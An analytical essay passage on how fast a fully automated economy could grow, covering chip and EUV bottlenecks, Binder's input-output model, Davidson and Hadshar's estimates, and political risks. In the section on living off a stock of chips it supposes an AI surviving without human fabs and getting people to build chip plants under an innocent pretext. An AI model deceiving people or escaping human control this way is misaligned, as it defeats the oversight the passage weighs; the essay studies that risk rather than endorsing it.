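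Inside a leading fab, vehicles on ceiling rails carry wafers in sealed boxes from one machine to the next, and software routes each box. The Samsung engineer writes that fabs making chips for AI are already fully automated except for the maintenance and repair of their equipment. Lee had guessed much the same in his debate with Cotra. The engineer's post is not an ideal source, because he relied heavily on the AI model Claude to write it and it gives ASML's output as 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. But he has spent more than three years building AI systems for fabs, and his claim about automation concerns work he sees first-hand.

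Even so, a fab with nobody handling wafers still has a large staff. TSMC expected its three Arizona fabs to employ about 6,000 people, or 2,000 each. Technicians clean the machines, replace worn parts and check that each machine works afterwards. Engineers adjust the settings and look for the causes of defects. They do much of this work on computers, so an AI that could do every remote job could take it over, but the technicians' work is physical.

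The Samsung engineer does not think a shortage of technicians will hold back chip production for long, because entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks and full qualification about two years. This is a good reason to expect that people could staff many more fabs, but it has no bearing on whether a fab could run without people. His evidence on that question is discouraging. He imagines a robot that confuses two similar seals and fits the wrong one in a $300 million machine. Fab owners would want months of testing before they trusted robots with such repairs.

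The engineers' job is hard because almost every step must succeed to get a good yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of chips come out right (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Raising the success rate of each step to 99.99% brings the yield to 90%. Finding the bad steps is slow, since a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and a wafer can take months to pass through the fab. The Samsung engineer says leading fabs have historically needed one to two years to raise yields. AI could analyse each batch much faster, but it would still have to wait for the wafers.

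A closed loop could avoid part of this wait by copying fabs that already work. Under Intel's long-standing "Copy Exactly!" policy, a new fab reproduces the machines, settings and even the pipework of an existing one so that it achieves the same yield sooner. Machines could use the same approach to make more of the same chips, and would need a new process only to make better ones.

### The dispute over Binder's growth estimates

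In 2026 Binder estimated that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year. Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether it could double its chip production that fast. One critic argued that this depended entirely on whether enormous spending could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. One commenter thought leading-edge chips were plausibly the main obstacle to doubling the world's equipment each year, but were still unlikely to prevent a fast industrial explosion.

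Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. He said the economy could offset longer lead times by building more capacity, and that he was describing an economy already arranged for growth, not the one that exists today. He admitted that he hadn't studied the point in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

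Binder's later work doesn't settle this. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* divides the economy into only 71 sectors and gives no separate results for chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds a delay between building a chip plant and getting it to work, and treats the time needed to raise yields as a limit that AI cannot remove. But it deliberately leaves out the time customers wait for equipment. This omission is reasonable for an economy that has been growing for years, because suppliers have had time to expand, but the wait for EUV machines could matter a great deal at the start.

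### Why a small share of cost proves little

Binder's argument is correct as far as cost is concerned. The burden of chips on an economy depends on the share of output it spends on them. If chips took 1% of output and became ten times as expensive, they would take about 9%, and the economy could still grow quickly. Likewise, in Binder's model, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the growth rate.

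But the share does not show what would happen if chips ran short. Suppose chips account for 1% of costs, and output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula that economists often use:

*Y* = *C*^0.01 × *R*^0.99

Here *C* is the supply of chips and *R* is everything else. In this formula other things can substitute for chips fairly easily, so halving the supply of chips cuts output by only 0.7%. If every machine instead needs a fixed number of chips, halving the supply halves the number of machines the economy can build. Chips made up 1% of costs in both cases before the shortage, so we can't tell from the cost share which case applies.

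Real machines are closer to the second case, at least in the short run. An average new car contains about 1,000 chips, Miller told a World Economic Forum podcast. They make up a small part of its price, yet a chip shortage in 2021 stopped carmakers from building millions of cars, because extra steel cannot replace the chip that controls the brakes. In 2024, Bain & Company's *Technology Report* warned that a 20% rise in demand would probably cause a shortage. An economy that doubled every year would need 100% more chips each year.

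Binder's figures also come from American industry, which buys all its EUV machines from the Netherlands. His method leaves out trade and assumes that each sector can make more of its products with the inputs it uses now. No American company has ever built a complete EUV machine, so in this case the method assumes what is in dispute.

### Whether more capacity can make up for long lead times

If a fab takes three years to build and start up, and the economy doubles every year, the economy will need eight times today's chip capacity by the time the fab opens, so it must always have seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. That is expensive but possible if chips are a small share of costs, so Binder is right about an economy that has been growing for some time.

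During the first three years, however, all the chips would come from fabs that people had started before the boom. ASML could not immediately equip new fabs either. If its production of EUV machines doubled every year from 70, it would reach 1,120 a year after four doublings, in 2030, while Patel forecasts about 100. ASML plans for the customers it expects and would surely build more if an automated economy ordered them. But Zeiss would have to expand before ASML could, and ASML before the fabs, so some of the delays would add up.

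The Samsung engineer estimates that AI able to do all digital work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of leading-edge capacity from 14% a year to only 16.8% to 18.2% over the next two or three years, even with capable humanoid robots. At 18.2% a year, capacity doubles about every four years. He calls the estimate a guess and says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML increase its output from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

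How soon this would hold back growth depends on how much computing each AI worker needs. Patel reckons that 3.5 EUV machines can support one gigawatt of AI chips, so the roughly 700 machines he expects to exist by 2030 could support at most 200 gigawatts. If each server draws 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 workers, as Binder estimates, 200 gigawatts is enough for

200,000,000 kW / 12 kW × 130 ≈ 2.2 billion workers.

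An industry that began with 20 million AI workers could double more than six times before it ran short of chips, assuming that fabs made leading-edge chips only for AI. If each worker needed 100 times as much computing, which is within the range Binder considers plausible, the same machines would support only 22 million workers, and chips would run short almost immediately. So Binder and his critics could settle much of their dispute by finding out how efficient human-level AI will be. Binder accepts that chips could slow growth a lot if AI needed 1,000 times more computing than he assumes, but he doesn't expect that to last long.

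### Older and simpler chips

A closed loop could also do without the most advanced chips. Motors, sensors and power supplies mostly use older types, which fabs make without EUV light. Three companies make lithography machines for these older chips, and a fab for them costs much less than one for advanced chips. According to Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook*, AI chips are high in value but low in volume, so they take up only a small part of the world's chip manufacturing capacity.

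Even the AI could run on chips made without EUV. TSMC used older lithography machines to make Nvidia's A100, the chip on which companies trained many of the leading AI models of 2022. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts. Nvidia's B200, a 2024 chip that does need EUV, does about 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts. The A100 uses about three times as much electricity for the same work. A machine economy with plenty of power could still use the older chips, but it would need about seven times as many.

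A fab can make fine patterns without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography by using older lithography machines, but it then has to split each pattern into two or four parts and deposit and etch material several times, which takes more deposition and etching equipment. It still needs pure silicon, masks and hundreds of other machines.

In 2021 a young American, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using second-hand equipment and chemicals he had bought. Chips that simple could control a valve or a motor, but they would be far too weak to run an AI. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, has 54 billion transistors. A machine economy might start with very simple chips and work its way up, as the industry did between 1960 and 2020. It could probably do this much faster than people did, because it would already know which methods worked, but nobody has tried.

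China's progress is some evidence of how hard it is to rebuild the advanced part of the chain. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government let the company's export licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure, so Chinese researchers have been trying to develop their own. TechSoda's *The Semiconductor Supercycle* cites a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that Chinese laboratories have reverse-engineered parts of the technology. That shows people can recover some of the knowledge without ASML's help, but getting this far has taken years, even in a country with a huge industry and many engineers.

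### Living off a stock of chips

An AI that lost its chip supply would still have the chips it already owned. If a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year, the time until only a share *x* of them is left is

*t* = ln(1/*x*) / −ln(1 − *f*)

| Chips that fail each year | Half left after | A tenth left after | A hundredth left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 45 years | 90 years |
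| 10% | 7 years | 22 years | 44 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 10 years | 21 years |

A failure rate of 10% a year is realistic for chips in heavy use. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days, a rate equivalent to 8 or 9% of the chips a year. Restarting the computer may have fixed some of those faults, but chips may also fail more often as they age.

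On Karnofsky's assumptions, 100,000 chips can run a million copies of a human-level AI. If 10% of chips failed each year, an AI population that started with ten million chips would still have about a million copies after 44 years. It could last longer by keeping spares switched off. If it ran one million chips and stored nine million, it would use 100,000 spares a year and could replace every failed chip for 90 years, provided the stored chips did not deteriorate. Fans, power supplies and memory would also need replacing, but robots could take many of these from discarded servers.

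Better software would also help. According to Forethought, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year. If it doubled every year for five years and then stopped, each chip could run 32 times as many copies. With 59% of the chips still working, the population would be 19 times its original size. It would then shrink by 10% a year, returning to its original size after another 28 years. Software can't replace a robot's broken sensor or motor controller, though, so the robots would need their own stock of spares.

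The need for new chips would therefore do little to deter an AI that only wanted to survive for a few decades. If its robots could run its power stations and do the repairs, it would have decades to get a fab running, perhaps one that made older types of chips. But it would have lost the people who knew how to run the fabs, so it would need much of that time to learn by trial and error.

An AI that wanted to grow would depend on chips much more. Without new ones, its stock would shrink every year instead of doubling, so people could limit the number of new AIs and robots as long as they ran the fabs. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the computer expert Gwern's website, argues that fabs are so few, expensive and vulnerable to governments that global regulation could slow progress in computing. The same features would help governments cut off an AI's chip supply, if they recognised the need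 in time and agreed to act. But fabs for older chips are cheaper and more common, and an AI could get people to build more of them for an innocent reason, because cars and household appliances use the same kinds of chips.

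## How fast a closed loop could grow

Once machines can make everything they need, including chips, their growth depends on how much new equipment they can make in a year with the equipment they have. Suppose equipment worth $1 billion makes $0.5 billion of new equipment a year. If the new equipment stands idle, the stock takes two years to double. If it goes to work at once and makes more equipment, the stock grows at a continuous rate *g* of 0.5 a year, and

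doubling time = ln 2 / *g* = 0.693 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years.

Binder gives his results as continuous rates, while economists usually quote annual percentages. A continuous rate of 0.5 means 65% growth over a year, because the additions also grow.

### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar apply this method to American manufacturing. Forethought gives the sector's 2022 output as $2.6 billion and its physical capital as $5.4 billion, but both figures must be meant in trillions. A single leading chip plant costs more than $5.4 billion, and Binder puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't affect the estimate, which depends only on the ratio of output to capital. Each dollar of capital yields 48 cents of output a year, so the capital stock would double in 2.1 years, or 1.4 with continuous reinvestment.

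Davidson and Hadshar round this to two years and then adjust it. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would slow growth a little. The estimate also ignores wages, which make up roughly half of production costs, but Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of robots. They also think very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. After these adjustments, they estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

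Even after these adjustments, the ratio counts food, medicines and clothes as manufacturing output, though they are no use for building factories. It also leaves out the equipment in the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. Power stations need a great deal of equipment per dollar of output, so the whole system would probably grow more slowly than manufacturing alone.

The other estimate starts from the five months that a $100,000 robot would take to earn back its price. That price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the cost of the buildings and machinery over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, and the robots would have to pay for the new factories within one year instead of ten, so the factory charge would be ten times as large. With a two-year doubling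 time, it would be five times as large. Even if a robot's entire price were factory cost, that would come to $500,000, and the robot would earn nearly that much, $480,000, in two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then bring it back to about one because AI would do the engineering and office work that makes up part of a robot's price today. They put less weight on this method, and they are less confident at the end of their appendix than in their summary, giving initial doubling times of "a few years".

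Both estimates assume that all output goes into more equipment. In a comment on the forum version of Forethought's note, a co-author points out that people now consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

### Binder's input-output model

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replaces the single ratio with an input-output table of 398 American industries and adds government data on the equipment each industry uses. The calculation then includes the mines and power stations but leaves out the food and clothes.

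The model describes the economy by a list of outputs, *x*, with one number for each industry in dollars a year. Three tables of numbers, or matrices, describe how the industries produce:

- *A* covers the inputs that production uses up. One entry, for example, gives the dollars of steel in each dollar's worth of cars.
- *B* covers equipment and buildings. It gives the value of the presses that carmakers must own for each dollar of cars they make in a year.
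- *D* covers depreciation. It gives the value of the presses that carmakers must replace each year, again for each dollar of cars.

With no foreign trade, everything the industries make has one of four uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B*(d*x*/d*t*) + *c*

Production uses up *Ax*, replacements for worn-out equipment take *Dx*, new equipment for expansion takes *B*(d*x*/d*t*), and people consume *c*. To find the fastest steady growth, Binder sets *c* to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate *g*. Output then rises by *gx* a year, so d*x*/d*t* = *gx*, and the equation becomes

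(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The left side is the output that remains after production and repairs, and the right side is the extra equipment that growth at rate *g* requires. The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra, guarantees that one value of *g* gives every industry a positive output. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which the economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine with a tape, also developed this theory of growth.

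### An example with two industries

An economy with only two industries is small enough to solve by hand. One makes materials and the other makes machines, and each dollar of yearly output requires the following:

| Required per $1 of yearly output | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up (*A*) | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Machines in place (*B*) | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Machines worn out each year (*D*) | $0.15 | $0.05 |

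Write *m* for the output of materials and *k* for the output of machines. Industry uses all the materials, so

*m* = 0.2*m* + 0.4*k*, which gives *k* = 2*m*.

The economy should therefore make twice as much machinery as materials, by value. Machines either replace worn-out ones or add to the stock:

*k* = 0.15*m* + 0.05*k* + *g*(1.5*m* + 0.5*k*)

If *m* is $100 million and *k* is $200 million, replacements take $25 million of machines a year and leave $175 million for growth. The two industries own $250 million of machines between them, so *g* = 175 / 250 = 0.7 a year. The economy doubles in 0.99 years.

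The growth rate depends heavily on the mix of industries. Suppose the same economy makes $100 million of materials but only $50 million of machines, and people consume the leftover materials. After replacements, $32.5 million of machines remain to expand a stock of $175 million, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.19. Rich countries today resemble this second economy. In Binder's fastest-growing version of the United States, machinery makes up about 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction nearly 20% instead of 5%.

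### What slows the growth

With real data and today's working hours, the model gives a growth rate of 0.61 if labour is free. But many factories close at night, so Binder prefers what the Census Bureau calls emergency utilisation, the output that plants could reach by working around the clock with normal stops for maintenance. He then adds costs one at a time. The table gives his growth rates and the doubling times that follow from them:

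| Costs included | Growth rate, emergency hours | Doubling time, emergency hours | Doubling time, today's hours | Doubling time, no stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
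| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 1.2 years |

Replacing workers costs little in this calculation because Binder assumes a $30,000 robot and uses his central estimate for the cost of computing. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency hours falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy takes a year and a half to double. The model therefore depends more on cheap, efficient AI than the small step in the table suggests.

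Poorer metal ores would hardly slow growth. Binder estimates that they would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Copper is the biggest problem among the major metals. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5%. An economy five times larger would have to use ore with about 0.25%. Halving the grade doubles the rock that miners must process and so roughly doubles the equipment they need, but mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Iron ore is so abundant that even tenfold extraction would raise equipment needs by at most 40%.

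Energy is a more serious problem. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, building enough to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder finds that a fully electric economy could grow at 0.50 a year on nuclear power, or at 0.45 on solar power with four hours of battery storage, using the costs he projects for 2030. A reader of the series objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

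These rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, although Binder says that step already accounts for replacing fossil fuels. The table is therefore too optimistic for an economy that no longer uses fossil fuels.

Delays slow growth because a factory under construction makes nothing. If new equipment starts work *L* years after other machines have made its parts, it reflects the size of the economy *L* years earlier, when output was smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*gL*). Growth without delays, *g*₀, then falls to the value of *g* that satisfies

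*g* = *g*₀ × *e*^(−*gL*).

Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Buildings make up about half of capital, so the overall average is about 0.29 years. With a *g*₀ of 0.70, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.59, the same as Binder's full model. For the solar economy, the formula lowers the growth rate from 0.45 to 0.40, which means doubling in 1.7 years.

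An average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction, since builders install the first materials at the start and the last at the end. Moorhouse writes in his summary of his interview with Binder that the estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under "heavy regulation". This is partly right if regulation only causes delay. An average wait of two years for buildings, equal to about four years of construction, lowers the 0.79 in the table to 0.49, which still allows the economy to double in 1.4 years. But the model does not cover a government refusing to permit a mine or a power station.

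For consumption, Binder uses a standard model of how much a patient planner would save:

actual growth rate = (*g* − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Values of 0.1 for ρ and 1.5 for η reproduce his results to within rounding. At the resulting rate of 0.32, people still reinvest more than half of the output left after replacements, far more than they do now. If they reinvested only a fifth of it, the rate would fall from 0.59 to about 0.12, with a doubling time of almost six years. The solar economy would grow at a rate of 0.08, close to China's during its boom, and double in nearly nine years.

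Binder also tests whether the United States is a special case. He computes free-labour rates for 18 industrial countries from coarser data and discards Ireland and Britain because their figures look unreliable. The remaining rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, and average 0.54. The comparison is good evidence that American data aren't unusual, but weaker evidence that the method is right, because these countries use similar machines and the same accounting conventions.

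### Getting there from today's economy

An economy that makes too few machines has to expand its machine industry first. Binder begins with a simple equation for this transition. Investors put a share *s* of today's output, *Y*, into a separate automated economy, which reinvests everything it makes. Its capital, *K*, grows through its own production and through their contributions:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

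Starting from nothing, it reaches

*K* = (*sY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1).

If each dollar of yearly output requires *v* dollars of capital, the automated economy equals the old one when *K* = *vY*. Total output has then doubled, after

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*s*) years.

With a *g* of 0.59 and a *v* of 3, roughly the American ratio, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if investors contribute 13% of output, about the share that now goes into buildings and equipment. It takes nearly nine years if they contribute 1%, and almost 13 if they contribute 0.1%. Cutting their contribution to less than a hundredth doesn't triple the wait, because the automated economy soon supplies most of its own growth.

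Binder's detailed model covers 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest to double, since they already make up a large share of the economy and need costly equipment. With emergency hours, half of output saved and delays averaging half a year, utilities take 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. Tearing down offices and shops to reuse their materials would save at most a few months.

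The model assumes that one planner directs all investment and makes no mistakes. Real investors might build too many smelters and too few bearing factories. But companies would probably have shifted towards heavy industry before AI could do every job, which would give the automated economy a head start. Four or five years is therefore a reasonable estimate for the first doubling, counted from the day machines can replace all workers.

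### Faster methods and doublings in weeks

So far Binder has held production methods fixed, apart from replacing workers. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and capital cheap, and an automated economy would use different ones. It could do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. It could also build lighter machines that wear out sooner, since in an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all its life.

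An automated economy could even go back to older methods. Binder calculates that the growth rate the American economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because factories replaced workers with machinery. A steel mill with many workers and little equipment was uneconomic at human wages, but could be profitable with cheap robots. Combining such changes, Binder estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or doubling in four to eight months.

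The case for removing offices is strong, but the gain from old methods is less certain. Steel from 1947 is similar enough to steel from 2017 to compare, but machinery has changed so much that prices alone are a poor guide. Clean energy is a bigger obstacle. In a later calculation without delays, Binder finds that an economy stripped of offices could grow at 1.15 a year on fossil fuels but only at 0.48 on today's solar technology. A solar power system takes about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as its construction requires, directly and through its suppliers. An economy that depends on these systems cannot grow faster than 1/1.6, or about 0.6 a year, however good its other machines are.

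A different kind of panel could relax this limit. Binder sketches a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year, with iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line. The system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. Counting the factories that make it and the time they take to build, he estimates that it could double in 16 days at best. The film depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the calculation covers only energy. Robots and chips need much longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that these might limit growth more.

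Davidson and Hadshar also arrive at a doubling time of days or weeks, but by comparison with animals. They use fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. They leave out bacteria, which multiply faster, because bacteria have no brains and may be too simple to build an economy. The animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly in an environment that supplies food. But flies and rats don't make steel or computers, and nobody knows whether machines that can make these things could copy themselves as fast. When a reader objected that engineers might do better than evolution, Davidson agreed that he had been wrong to call the animals' speed an upper limit.

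The other argument for such speeds relies on experience. In many industries, costs fall by half each time production has doubled a certain number of times. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before robots become half as costly to make, which would halve the doubling time. If it takes three doublings, the first three last a year each, the next three last six months each, and so on:

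3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years.

However many doublings followed, they would then take no more than six years in total, so some physical limit must stop the acceleration. They set the limit at 10¹⁴ humanoids, a billion times the number people had built by 2025. At 100 watts each, these would use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. When the limit was reached, the doubling time would have shrunk from a year to a few days if costs fell slowly, to a few hours in the middle case, and to less than a second in the fastest case. The last result is impossible, which shows how little the method can establish about the distant future.

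The starting point also matters because humanoids are few enough to multiply a billionfold, while world industry could double just under eight times before its solar panels covered all land. Over those doublings, a one-year doubling time would fall to about two months if costs halved after every three doublings, or about four months if they halved after every five. Davidson and Hadshar concede that factories and infrastructure could slow growth if their costs fell more slowly than robot costs. These limits make doubling in months much more plausible than doubling in hours, at least on Earth and with machines of ordinary size.

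### What economists forecast

Most economists expect far less. Binder cites Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that companies would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in that time, so he was not describing a closed loop.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI will affect growth like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. Electric light made people more productive, but once everyone had it, growth returned to its normal rate, at a higher level of output. The dynamo and the microscope stand for technologies with longer-lasting effects on growth. A closed loop would differ from all three because it could sustain rapid growth without further inventions, by making more of the same machines.

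Doubling the number of machines does not double output while people are still necessary. Suppose output is *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, where *K* is the stock of machines and *L* is the amount of labour. Doubling the machines raises output by only 32%, because the same number of people have to operate them. Each further doubling raises output by 32% again, so each added machine adds less output than the one before. But if factories can make robot workers, *L* doubles along with *K*, and output doubles too.

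Trammell and Korinek, who surveyed economic models of advanced AI, also concluded that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not. They found that wages could rise or fall, because workers would receive a shrinking share of rapidly growing output. The survey is useful evidence because it does not depend on Binder's data, but it does not estimate how likely full automation is.

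Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider whether AI could make growth about ten times faster. They give three reasons it could. First, AI workers could multiply along with machines, as in the formula, and more workers can also produce more new ideas. Second, the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Third, automating many tasks in a short period would itself cause a jump in output. They weigh these reasons against nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and a slower pace of automation.

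Once the forecasts share a common scale, much of the disagreement turns out to be about automation:

| Forecast or scenario | Work that AI and robots take over | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy in recent decades | – | About 3% a year | 23 years |
| Acemoglu | About 5% of tasks in ten years | Less than 0.1 points a year extra | Almost unchanged |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, tenfold acceleration | Most work | About 30% a year | 2.6 years |
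| Binder, with consumption | All work | 38% a year | 2.2 years |
| Binder, everything reinvested | All work | 80% a year | 1.2 years |

Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a forecast of slow growth is a forecast that full automation won't happen, which makes it "a claim about technology rather than economics". He is right about Acemoglu, and largely right about Jones and Tonetti, who get slow growth because machines take over some tasks late or never. But he overstates the case if he means that full automation guarantees an explosion. Growth would also depend on economics and politics, through how much people reinvest and what governments permit. Low reinvestment alone could stretch the doubling time from about one year to six, though the economy would still grow several times faster than it does now. The evidence for rapid growth after full automation is therefore fairly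 strong, but doubling every year would also require people to put nearly everything into more machines.

### What industry averages hide

A shortage of any small part could hold back growth just as a shortage of chips could, and Binder's model would hardly reflect it. Suppose every robot needs a sensor whose makers could already supply eight times the present demand but can expand by only 20% a year. Robot production could double about three times before the shortage began, but after that it could not grow faster than 20% a year for long.

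Some of the averages combine scarce materials with plentiful ones. The American tables from 2017 put gold and silver mines in the same industry as iron mines. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. Manufacturers would use less gold long before costs rose that far, but electronics makers would first need good substitutes. Dysprosium could also be hard to supply. The magnets in strong motors contain a little of it to withstand heat, and miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare-earth metals to get enough. Ferrite magnets, the common type without rare earths, store about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that used them would be larger or weaker.

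The official value of old equipment is another source of error. Binder's data subtract depreciation, so a lathe that has lost half its value counts as half a lathe, even if it still cuts as many shafts as a new one. Binder notes that machines often lose value because they are obsolete, not because they have worn out. A growing economy has to build new lathes at full price. If new machines in the two-industry example cost twice as much as the present stock is worth, and spending on replacements stays the same, the growth rate falls from 0.7 to 175 / 500 = 0.35. The true effect is probably smaller, since many old machines do work less well, and a fast-growing economy would have few machines old enough to need replacing.

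Demand could eventually limit growth. One reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy kept doubling. At first consumers wouldn't need to, because factories in the model buy nearly everything from one another. But private owners expand their factories to sell to consumers eventually. If people wanted at most 100 times what they consume now, the economy would reach that level after fewer than seven doublings, and most owners would then have little reason to keep expanding.

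Rivalry could keep growth going beyond that point. Binder compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. Governments that feared such a gap might subsidise factories that no customer needed. Replies to the reader's question also mention ideological projects to remake the world, which have no natural limit. An AI that controlled the factories would not need human customers.

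Energy and heat limit growth regardless of who buys the output. After the transition, covering all land with panels would take eight doublings, or about nine years at Binder's rate of 0.59 and about 17 years at 0.32. The thin-film cells would reach material limits sooner, using up the known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, five times what people use today. Iodine also occurs in seawater, and cells without caesium may be possible. Nuclear power needs far less land, but its waste heat would noticeably warm the planet after six doublings, which take only about seven years at a rate of 0.59.

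## Whether people could keep a closed loop under control

A closed loop would need no human labour, but humans could still own it. The physicist Freeman Dyson assumed that they would. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, he imagined an "egg machine" whose descendants could build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens, with their programs "always under human control". He thought such machines could permanently solve the economic problems of rich and poor countries if people used them wisely, but would quickly lead to ecological disaster if they did not.

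### What the owners could provide

Forethought expects cheap machine labour to make it possible to relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the material comfort that only the very rich have now. Binder writes that every human could have the living standard of a wealthy American within a decade or so of full automation. That would take more than ten times today's physical output.

The date fits his growth estimates. Suppose the economy reinvests half of what it makes, so that total output has to reach 20 times today's level for people to receive ten times as much. If the first doubling takes 4.5 years and each later one takes 20 months, which is Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half, the wait is

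4.5 + (log₂20 − 1) × 20/12 ≈ 10 years.

People would not feel richer at first, because investors would outbid households for machinery and builders. Binder therefore expects the prices of physical goods to rise before they fall.

The estimate describes what the machines could make, not whether their owners would share it. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people are undernourished. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed a remedy in a later plan called AI 2040. According to the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, the plan would pay each citizen a dividend of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. Paying the lower sum to 340 million Americans would cost $340 trillion a year, about 11 times the present American economy, so the plan works only if output or prices first rise enormously.

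### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable, because a ruler who depends on people has to give them something in return. Some rulers can already ignore the public because they live off oil revenue. Binder writes that every state could become like these petrostates if automated factories supplied its government with money and weapons.

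The change would be greatest in the army and the police. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Robot soldiers would obey whoever held the access codes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by the humans who control superintelligent AI as a separate danger. Those humans could be a government or the management of a company.

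Norway is a partial counterexample. It was an established democracy when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969, and it still is. Elections and courts can evidently survive when a state becomes rich without taxing its people more. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and serve in its army, so its experience cannot show whether democracy would survive once a state no longer needed workers or soldiers.

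### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder applies the same reasoning to rival countries. A state with few people but an automated industry could field more firepower than a much more populous one without it. A head start would also matter. If two countries had equal industries that doubled every year once machines ran them, and one started two years earlier, it would be producing four times as much by the time its rival began. Both would then grow at the same rate, so the leader would keep its fourfold advantage, and the gap between their output of steel or drones would double every year.

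A two-year lead gives a much smaller advantage if growth is slower. If industry doubles every 2.2 years, a rate that leaves some output for consumption, it grows by a factor of only 1.9 in two years. At the world economy's present 3% annual growth, it would grow by 6%. A country that started with a quarter of its rival's industry would need the whole fourfold gain from faster growth just to catch up.

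Forethought's podcast with Davidson and MacAskill suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. But a larger economy does not reliably have better technology. India's economy is about three times as large as the Netherlands', but only the Dutch make EUV lithography machines. The claim is more plausible if the larger economy also has many more AI researchers and laboratories, as a country that led in both AI and robots would.

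The podcast also discusses whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage and win the industrial race after losing the race to AGI. They might be able to hold down consumption and reinvest more, which would soon put them well ahead of a rival that started out equal. But democracies can also hold down consumption in an emergency. The United States spent around 40% of its output on the war in 1944.

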